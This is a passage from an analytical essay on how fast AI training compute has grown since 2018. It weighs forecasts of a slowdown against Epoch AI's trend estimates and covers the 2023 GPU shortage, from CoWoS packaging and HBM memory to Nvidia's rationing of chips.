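Part of the evidence for a slowdown was the timing of OpenAI's releases. About 250 days separated GPT-1 and GPT-2, 500 separated GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 1,000 separated GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI said in mid-2023 that it was not yet training GPT-5, and Lohn found this believable given the cost. But GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute still grew 4.6-fold a year between those two models.

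Lohn then used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to estimate how performance would improve with spending. He assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million and converted OpenAI's fitted curve into dollars and success rates. A $10 million model would solve a problem on about 64 per cent of attempts, a $100 million model on 74 per cent, and a trillion-dollar model on 91 per cent. Developers had already reached 94.4 per cent by using GPT-4 in cleverer ways.

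This is a case where ingenuity did better than scale, but like Thompson's ImageNet projection, it estimates the cost of accuracy on only one kind of test. Lohn acknowledged that small improvements might lead to valuable abilities.

His download figures are harder to interpret. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the two most popular language models in July 2023 had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and each had over 40 million downloads a month. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion-parameter version. But the count excludes the most capable models, such as GPT-4, because people used them through their owners' services. Lohn acknowledged that this could bias the data.

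He had a stronger argument from running costs. The cost of running a model rises roughly in proportion to its parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule training compute rises with their square, so

running cost ∝ √(training cost)

A hundredfold increase in training spending makes each answer about ten times as expensive. By this formula, GPT-4 would have cost $0.24 per thousand tokens to run, twice what OpenAI charged. Lohn thought the true cost was closer to $0.04, because companies could use a smaller network and fewer bits for each parameter.

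That gives companies a good reason to avoid very large networks, but a much weaker reason to train with less compute. They can train a small network on far more data, or train a large one and use its answers to train smaller ones, a method called distillation. Lohn described both methods, and either can use a great deal of training compute to produce a model that is cheap to run.

Grok 3, released fourteen months after his report, used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. That is fivefold growth a year between the two releases, the same as the average since 2020. The slowdown he found was real, but Grok 3, the next record, showed no sign of the further decline in willingness to scale up that he suspected.

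Signs of it did appear later in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training.)

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that another hundredfold step, to about 10^27 FLOP, would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He did not expect a new run of that size before 2027. OpenAI could also get similar gains at lower cost by training existing models to reason.

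Lohn told Transformer that companies now have to divide their compute between pretraining, later training and running finished models, and that the choice comes down to economics. He thought xAI had tried to force results from Grok by spending heavily. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. In 2022 he and Musser had recommended investing in talent and algorithms partly because they expected compute to become too expensive soon. His newer argument for algorithms applies even when a developer can afford the compute, because Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model and, by Transformer's account, was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

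## How fast training compute has grown since 2018

In April 2021 the largest training runs seemed to have stopped growing. The researcher Alex Lyzhov had added seven newer models to OpenAI's 2018 chart and found that the record for training compute had doubled less than once in the three years since, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites his finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Staying on the old trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

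Lyzhov was right that the record for training compute had stalled, but it soon began rising again. It grew about fourfold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in mid-2025. The trend since then is much less certain.

### The pause in the record

The case for a pause depended heavily on one estimate of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. An earlier calculation had put it at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times as much as AlphaGo Zero and close to the old trend. That calculation assumed that each of 600 agents had trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days probably covered the whole league of agents. Using DeepMind's later paper, in which 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, he estimated 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Another reader lowered this to 6 × 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused single chips with the boards that carry several of them. The highest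 estimate is 40 times the lowest, and if it is right, there was no pause in 2019.

Others accepted that there had been a pause but disagreed about its cause. One reader suggested that disruptions to chip supply and demand had caused it, in which case it might be temporary. Another thought the problem was money. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, and a developer would need a reason to spend more, such as a product that earned the money back. That was sensible, but OpenAI trained GPT-4, with 67 times GPT-3's compute, without waiting for such revenue. It finished the training about three months before it released ChatGPT.

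AlphaGo Zero's compute is uncertain too. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 used about twice as much, but in the 2022 dataset AlphaGo Zero used more than GPT-3 and held the record until August 2021. In October 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model in the Georgetown report, set a new record with four times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

A fourfold rise in four years is a doubling every 24 months, the pace of Moore's law. Carey had suggested that growth might slow to that pace once the fast trend ended, and in late 2021 the record seemed to support him. But ten months after Megatron-Turing's release, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with about 20 times as much compute.

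Training runs below the record had grown a lot. DeepMind had used far more compute to train its Go programs than anyone was then using for other models, so other developers could greatly increase the compute they used without setting a record. By the end of 2021, five language models had passed AlphaGo Zero in training compute.

### Two trends or one

OpenAI had fitted its trend line to 15 results, while Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models published between 1952 and 2022. They included models that learned from data, advanced the state of the art and met at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Models from 2020 onwards were too new for such tests, so the researchers chose them by judgement. They counted only final training runs and expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of two.

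They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute.

| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

"Large-scale" models used an unusually large amount of compute for their time. The researchers compared each model with others published within about two years of it, and called it large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average. They first picked the models by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their picks. They said they were not confident in the distinction, and named 13 models that could reasonably be classified either way. Lower thresholds changed the result little, giving the large-scale models doubling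 times of up to 11.6 months.

People usually remember the paper for a doubling time of about six months, which applies to regular-scale models or to all models pooled together. The largest models, which stall forecasts are about, doubled only every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of February 2025 would have used about 10^25 FLOP, but Grok 3 used 46 times as much. The six-month rate would have given 5 × 10^25 FLOP, still too low by a factor of nine. Separating the largest models was a reasonable way to describe past growth, but it predicted frontier compute less accurately than the six-month rate did.

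The paper's appendix on record-setting models already contained a reason to distrust the slower rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero flatten the trend line through the records, as they did Cottier's cost trend, because they came early in the period. Master appeared in January 2017 with 22 times the compute of any earlier model, and Zero doubled that within the year. AlphaGo Zero had the opposite effect in OpenAI's 2018 data, where it came near the end and made growth look faster. Without the two programs, the record from 2016 to 2022 doubled every 7.5 months, and the trend line explained 93 per cent of the variation, compared with 66 per cent when they were included.

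Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise. They also listed four possible causes:

- The chip shortage that began in 2020 had pushed graphics cards to as much as three times their list price in Germany and Austria.
- Large clusters were hard to build and mistakes on them were expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and it could not afford to train the model again.
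- Budgets might not keep growing at a constant rate once runs cost millions of dollars.
- Companies might have trained larger models without announcing them.

Only the budget explanation implies a lasting limit, and GPT-4 soon showed that budgets could still rise a lot. The other explanations describe delays and fit what happened better, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The 2022 paper also checked OpenAI's 2018 estimate against the paper's own larger dataset. Over almost the same period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, compute in that dataset doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months was therefore reasonable for those years. Among the seven large-scale models from late 2015 to the end of 2017, compute doubled faster, every three months.

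From the end of 2017 to early 2022, training compute across all models doubled every 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole decade is 5.7 months, longer than for either part, because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, a twentieth of that, so a single line through both periods is flatter than either. The drop probably reflects which models happened to be in the sample around the break, and it shows that even a careful estimate can change by months depending on the start date.

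### Fourfold to fivefold a year

In 2024 Epoch AI, which treats the 2022 paper as its own earlier work, repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with no clear change of pace. For the period since the previous study, it estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, so two years of data could hardly distinguish much faster growth from a return to Moore's law.

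Compute growth at the frontier did change pace. Using its top-ten definition of the frontier instead of the threshold based on standard deviations, Epoch AI found, like Lohn, that a line with a bend fitted the data better than a straight one. The bent line fitted better in all 1,000 resampled versions of the data, with or without the two Go programs. After the bend, compute grew 4.2-fold a year without the Go programs and 3.3-fold with them. The date of the bend is less certain, somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

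Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown as the end of a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available. Once they realised that larger networks worked better, they could scale up very quickly by using more existing chips. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

If this is right, the 3.4-month doubling time reflected a period of catching up. Lohn and Musser give a similar explanation when they point to the difficulty of training one model on thousands of chips. But they expected this difficulty to hold back larger models in the future, while Epoch AI argues that it had already slowed growth by 2018 and that developers kept increasing training compute fourfold a year despite it.

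Language models went through a similar change later. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field. Growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, although the estimate ranges from 3.1-fold to 7.3-fold. The largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew about fivefold a year, and Meta's about sevenfold, with wide margins of error.

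To check its finding that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4's release date, fourfold growth gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's actual training compute is estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Gemini Ultra, the projected range is 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate of actual compute is 5 × 10^25.

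This was a weak test, because both models were already in the data that produced the growth rates. With only the data available before GPT-3, a forecaster would have found 3.2-fold growth among notable models and 6.9-fold at the frontier. From these rates, the forecaster would have predicted that the largest training run of March 2023 would use between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the range is wide.

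Grok 4 is a better test because it came out after the analysis. Extrapolating from GPT-3, fourfold annual growth gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and fivefold gives 1.3 × 10^27. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, near the bottom of that range. No stall forecast from the period was as accurate with such a simple method.

### Why the estimates differ

The published growth rates range from less than 1.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from the choice of models and dates.

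| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | record-holders | 2018–2020 | under 1.4x | over 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest, without the two Go programs | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
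| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | five largest language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI gives the dashboard figure in the last row a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The figure avoids the AlphaGo problem because it starts after those programs and counts only language models, so it is a good measure for the models people now argue about. It also leaves out the pause, which makes it unsuitable as an average since 2018.

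The doubling time calculated from the record alone depends heavily on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days in October 2017, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). Grok 4, 93 months later, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3,100 times as much. That is 11.6 doublings, or one every 8.0 months. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, in May 2020. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much 62 months later, which is 10.6 doublings, or one every 5.8 months.

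| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | 2x | 32 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 34 | 67x | 5.6 months |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 23 | 22x | 5.2 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 62 | 1,600x | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 93 | 3,100x | 8.0 months |

The compute record doubled every eight months if measured from AlphaGo Zero, and every 5.8 months if measured from GPT-3. Nearly all the difference comes from the 31 months between the two models, when the record doubled only once. Both figures are correct, but the choice of starting point can make growth look modest or rapid. Starting from GPT-3 better shows how fast developers were expanding language models, while starting from AlphaGo Zero is a fairer test of forecasts made in 2018.

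The dashboard's 10,000-fold growth since 2020 is larger than the 1,600-fold rise from GPT-3 because the dashboard starts from a lower baseline. It follows a trend through the five largest language models at each date, and GPT-3 was well above that trend when it came out.

By any of these measures, the 3.4-month doubling trend ended long ago. If the record for training compute had kept doubling at that pace after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 2.8 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 55,000 times as much as Grok 4, and would have cost about $27 trillion at Grok 4's cost per operation. Carey, Pesenti, and Lohn and Musser were right that growth could not continue at that pace.

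The forecasters were also right that growth would slow, but even at the slower rate, the compute used in the largest training run grew more than a thousandfold in about five years. The only evidence of anything like a stall is that record's growth between late 2017 and 2021. The case for a stall was strongest in early 2021, but a forecaster who claimed then to have been right would have been badly wrong within two years.

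### The evidence since Grok 4

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which includes data from July 2026. Several leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so an undisclosed run may be larger.

The fivefold average since 2020 can't show whether growth has continued, because it responds slowly to recent changes. If no model had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by November 2026, the record would have been flat for 16 months, but its average growth since GPT-3 would still be 3.1-fold a year. A 16-month pause wouldn't show that growth had ended either, because the pause between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 lasted about twice as long.

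GPT-5's modest pretraining run is the best-known sign of a slowdown, but people expected a much larger run partly because of how OpenAI names its models. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, as it would require roughly fivefold annual growth. On that schedule, a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have been due in early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, under pressure from competitors.

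You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027 implies slower growth, since that is only twice Grok 4's total. If no run of any kind passed that level before January 2027, the record would have grown about 1.6-fold a year since Grok 4. But his forecast covers only pretraining, and developers have been rapidly increasing the compute they use for the training that follows it, so total training compute could pass 10^27 FLOP earlier. Epoch AI's researchers thought this later training could not keep growing at its recent pace for much more than a year, and that developers would then have reason to return to larger pretraining runs.

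There is very little evidence of how much compute many recent models used. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but labels the estimate "speculative". Epoch started from an estimate for a smaller, older Anthropic model, assumed that Opus 4 used more, and noted that it could be on the scale of other developers' new models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence is a comment from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth slowed last year.

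Counting the models above a compute threshold could help, since a count depends less on one extraordinary project. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated growth of 4.6-fold a year and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Secrecy affects the count too. Even in 2023, Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 44 of 70 notable new models, and models enter the dataset some time after they are trained. A low count in January 2027 might therefore reflect missing data rather than slower growth.

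Outsiders have tried to estimate training compute from hardware. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 and compares them with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. On those figures, the speed of the largest training systems would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. He guesses that the Abilene site could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Grok 4's total, though this doesn't show that OpenAI has used it that way.

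Another guess, from mid-2026, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has not confirmed it, and it relies on outsiders' assumptions about the hardware. If it is right, the record is well above Grok 4 but below the trend, since fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would be enough to close that gap.

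Enough hardware exists for a training run that keeps pace with fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would require a run of 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. A developer with that data centre could stay on the trend if it set aside the centre's other work for three months, which OpenAI declined to do on a similar scale for GPT-5.

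There is also some evidence that the pace will be harder to keep up. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and if runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from fivefold to about threefold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

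Sales of new chips, measured by their total computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, its share of the world's computing capacity doubles every year. Grok 4 used so little of that capacity that the doubling could continue for several years. But an individual developer has far fewer chips, and has to take them from research and paying customers.

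## The GPU shortage of 2023 and the belief that chip supply would cap model size

In 2023 OpenAI did not have enough chips for both its research and its customers. Demand had surged after ChatGPT, and orders for Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of the day, far exceeded what Nvidia could deliver. That spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the era of giant models was ending. He did not argue that chip supply would soon cap model size, but his remark and the shortage together suggested it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H100, expected the shortage to ease within about eighteen months.

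### What was scarce

An H100 accelerator is a package of seven pieces of silicon, and the shortage affected some parts of the package much more than others. Counts of whole accelerators, such as the Georgetown report's 35 million a year, don't show this difference. In July 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) examined the supply chain part by part.

Nvidia had no trouble getting processor wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints the chips. Sales of computers, phones and ordinary data-centre chips were so weak that TSMC was using less than 70 per cent of its capacity for that generation of chips. Nvidia ordered many of its wafers early, and TSMC stored them until it could finish the packages.

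High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was harder to get. One company, SK Hynix, made over 95 per cent of the type used in the H100. HBM cuts the time a chip spends waiting for data. Each stack has eight layers of memory on a base chip and a connection 1,024 bits wide, 16 times as wide as that of a standard memory module. The main version of the H100 has five stacks.

Packaging was the tightest constraint. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold enough wires to connect HBM to a processor, so TSMC places the memory and processor side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring, then mounts the sheet on a base. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The sheet is too large for a chip-printing machine to expose at once, so TSMC prints it in sections, and larger sheets are more likely to crack. Nearly all leading AI accelerators, including those from Nvidia's competitors,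 depended on CoWoS.

Weak demand elsewhere gave the AI industry spare processor capacity, but CoWoS and HBM already served mainly AI. According to Patel and colleagues, AI demand had used up all the slack in both by the first quarter of 2023. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled.

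### Prices, waits and orders

In August 2023 an H100 card cost about $30,000. AIwire (2023) estimated that buyers would spend $16.5 billion on H100s that year, enough for 550,000 cards at that price. It also cited a *Barron's* writer's estimate that each card cost Nvidia $3,320 to make, about a ninth of the retail price.

*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a widely read post based on conversations with people at cloud companies and AI startups, put the price of a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $460,000. A startup that ordered 5,000 chips might get 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. Other buyers waited longer, and delivery times of 36 to 52 weeks became normal for H100 servers, according to *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* (T0@st).

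Pascal guessed how many H100s the main buyers wanted:

| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, an AI startup | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or 100,000 or more |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle | 30,000 each |
| Smaller cloud companies | 100,000 in total |
| Anthropic, Character, Helsing and Mistral | 10,000 each |

The post's total of 432,000 chips includes 100,000 for Meta. At $35,000 each, the chips would have cost about $15 billion, as much as Nvidia's data-centre business would earn in ten months at its latest quarterly rate. Pascal warned that the total counted some chips twice, because a cloud company and its customer might both want the same ones. Fear of the shortage also added to demand, since some companies ordered chips before they needed them.

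Nvidia's sales were growing very fast, although the backlog looked enormous next to the company's past sales. Its data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 was $47.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, more than three times the combined cost of all the chips on Pascal's list.

### What Altman said about giant models

At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was at an end and that OpenAI would make models better in other ways. According to AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023), this meant that the trend towards ever-larger models might soon end. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, Meyer (2023) wrote that bigger language models were not the future and reported VentureBeat's suggestion that cost was behind Altman's remark.

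Altman was talking about parameter counts. The Decoder's *Large language models* reports that he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster chip clock speeds, which stopped being a good measure of performance. He said parameter counts might still grow, but developers should focus on what models could do, perhaps by combining several smaller ones. This does not imply less training compute, because a developer can train a smaller network on more data. He also gave no sign that a lack of chips was the reason to shift focus away from parameter counts.

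A few weeks later, Sam Altman met about 20 developers in London, and one of them, Raza Habib of the startup Humanloop, published an account. OpenAI had it taken down, but copies survived. According to Habib (2023), *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Altman said that people had misread his April remark and that OpenAI's own data showed larger models still performed better. He said the company had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years and could not keep up that rate, but their size would probably double or triple each year.

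In the best-known report of the meeting, *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, Kahn (2023) left out the words "each year". He wrote that future models would be only two or three times bigger than GPT-4 and that exponential growth could not continue. But doubling every year is exponential growth, and it makes a model 16 times as large after four years, while tripling makes it 81 times as large. Habib had described slower growth, but Kahn's readers would have understood something close to a cap.

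Neither version makes clear whether Altman meant parameters or compute by "size." If he meant parameters, doubling or tripling them every year would multiply compute four- to ninefold under the Chinchilla rule, a range that includes the fivefold annual growth since 2020. If he meant compute, his forecast was too low.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had 200 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-4. That estimate suggests Altman was right when he predicted in April 2023 that developers would improve models without making them bigger, though training compute kept rising.

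### Delayed products and capped training runs

Altman blamed the chip shortage for product delays. Habib mentions slow and unreliable service, and limits on customers' access to fine-tuning, in which they train a model further on their own data. OpenAI also could not offer most customers the version of GPT-4 that handled 32,000 tokens at a time, and it had put off a wide release of image input until 2024. Pascal quotes Altman: "We're so short on GPUs the less people use our products the better".

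Running a finished model for many people and training a larger one draw on the same stock of chips, so a company can protect one only by giving fewer chips to the other. According to Pascal, OpenAI was short of chips for both, and Altman would have chosen more capacity for serving users.

Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, said the shortage was limiting both product launches and model training in ways outsiders could not see, but he did not forecast a stall: "Things will accelerate once supply meets demand." Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Kahn that GPUs were the main constraint even for a company with access to Microsoft's infrastructure. She argued that a few large companies controlled the technology because only they could afford the equipment.

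Forecasts of how long the shortage would last also assumed that it would end.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | July 2023 | H100 sold out until the first quarter of 2024 |
| Pascal | August 2023 | large orders hard to fill until at least the end of 2023, possibly into 2024 |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive | 2023 | packaging shortage eases, probably towards the end of 2024 |
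| Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman | September 2023 | packaging shortage eases in a year and a half, or about March 2025 |

Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reports both of the company's forecasts. Liu said that TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs and that the problem was temporary. He attributed it to a "shortage of our CoWoS capacity" rather than a shortage of AI chips.

The shortage would have had to be much worse to cap training. Elon Musk suggested that GPT-5 might need 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to increase its shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter, or 50,000 about every 11 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, seven times the compute of GPT-4. The order that Pascal guessed OpenAI wanted would therefore have kept training compute growing fivefold a year until about the middle of 2024.

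There is some evidence of a delay at the frontier. If the record for training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's release, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP in March 2024. Grok 3, the first model known to have passed that level, came out eleven months later, very close to the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP the trend had reached by then. A year of scarce chips followed by one very large cluster would produce this pattern, but so would developers' choices about what to train or an unpublished run.

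### How the industry added supply

TSMC could expand packaging faster than processor production, which would have required another advanced chip factory. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant larger than all its others combined, with room to process perhaps a million wafers a year. The building was far from full, so TSMC could add machines without waiting for construction. Some of its machines for packaging phone chips could also do part of the work. Wei said that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024.

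Without that head start, the shortage might have lasted much longer. TSMC also announced a nearly $2.9 billion packaging plant, which was rumoured to open no earlier than 2027. Specialist packaging companies could have helped but had little reason to take the risk. If they ruin an ordinary package, they lose one chip, while a failed AI package can waste hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of processors and memory. The industry was also lucky that phone and computer sales were weak. If they had been strong in 2023, processor wafers might have been scarce too, and TSMC could not have fixed that by adding packaging machines.

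According to Epoch AI, spending on H100s rose from $1.83 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $4.86 billion in the second, in 2025 dollars, while Altman was complaining of a shortage. If growth held at Epoch AI's rates of about sixfold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since, the industry added roughly 60 times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023.

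A shortage means that buyers want more than sellers can supply at the current price, but supply can still be growing quickly. In 2023, the same surge in demand caused both the shortage and the fastest growth in supply. Anyone who took the shortage as evidence that compute growth would soon stall mistook a gap between demand and supply for a limit on supply.

Waiting times seem to have fallen early in 2024, about when Patel and colleagues expected. T0@st reported that supply had stabilised and that some organisations were selling chips they no longer needed because renting from a cloud company had become cheaper. T0@st was relaying industry rumour, so the date is approximate. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose to $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 2.4 times the previous year's.

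### Who got the chips

Nvidia could have raised prices until demand matched supply. According to Pascal, it raised them somewhat, but mostly it rationed chips among its customers. It favoured well-known companies and promising startups, and wanted to know who would use the chips cloud companies bought. It was less generous to cloud companies developing rival chips. Customers could also get a larger share by ordering more and paying more in advance.

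This system protected the largest training runs from much of the shortage. The biggest buyers reportedly acquired up to 150,000 H100s each, while smaller companies struggled to find a few hundred. Some large companies had other options. Musk told investors in July 2023 that Tesla might not need Dojo, the $1 billion supercomputer it was building, if Nvidia could supply enough GPUs, Quartz reported.

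Even large companies had to ration their chips. Microsoft added a warning about GPU supply to the risks in its annual report, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft's own employees had to queue for GPUs, and suspected that OpenAI was taking most of them.

The five largest cloud and internet companies increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 per cent in early 2024 to about 71 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total supply of chips therefore matters less for forecasting the largest training run than the number of chips one company can put in one place.

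The largest AI clusters grew quickly once deliveries improved. Pascal's post put GPT-4's training cluster at 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100. At the speeds the post gives, even the higher figure equals only about 11,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and an Amazon site for Anthropic reached 300,000 that June. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The size of the largest cluster has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and most of that growth came after the shortage that had seemed to threaten it.

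### Shortages since 2023

OpenAI ran short of GPUs again in 2025, even though it had far more than in 2023. In the spring, a craze for cartoon images made with ChatGPT used so much capacity that the company borrowed computing power from its researchers, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion*. In July, Altman expected OpenAI to have well over a million GPUs running by the end of the year, 20 times as many as Pascal had guessed it wanted in 2023. In August, according to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. OpenAI had already trained those models, so the shortage limited how many people could use them.

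But borrowing compute from research does slow the development of new models, and the pressure has continued. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to a summary in its *Our latest work*. If serving customers is more profitable than training a larger model, companies may use new chips for that first. A shortage of chips could then slow the growth of training runs even while supply expands quickly.

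Memory is the scarce component in 2026. Epoch AI also estimated that month that memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. That share alone does not prove a shortage, because it also rises when designers put more memory on each chip.

This shortage may take longer to fix than the one in 2023. Patel and colleagues described stacking and packaging the layers as the main difficulty with HBM at that time, and manufacturers could expand that work with more equipment. If the memory layers are now scarce, manufacturers have to either take wafers away from memory for phones and computers, which raises prices for other buyers, or build new factories, which takes years.

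The supply of AI chips has kept growing since the 2023 shortage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than three times the computing power of all the H100s that AIwire expected Nvidia to sell in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth across the industry has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

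## Why investment after ChatGPT exceeded the forecasts

Chip makers expanded supply quickly after 2023 because their customers kept paying. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. A forecast that cost would stop this growth is therefore mainly a forecast of how much companies are willing to spend.

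### What companies spent

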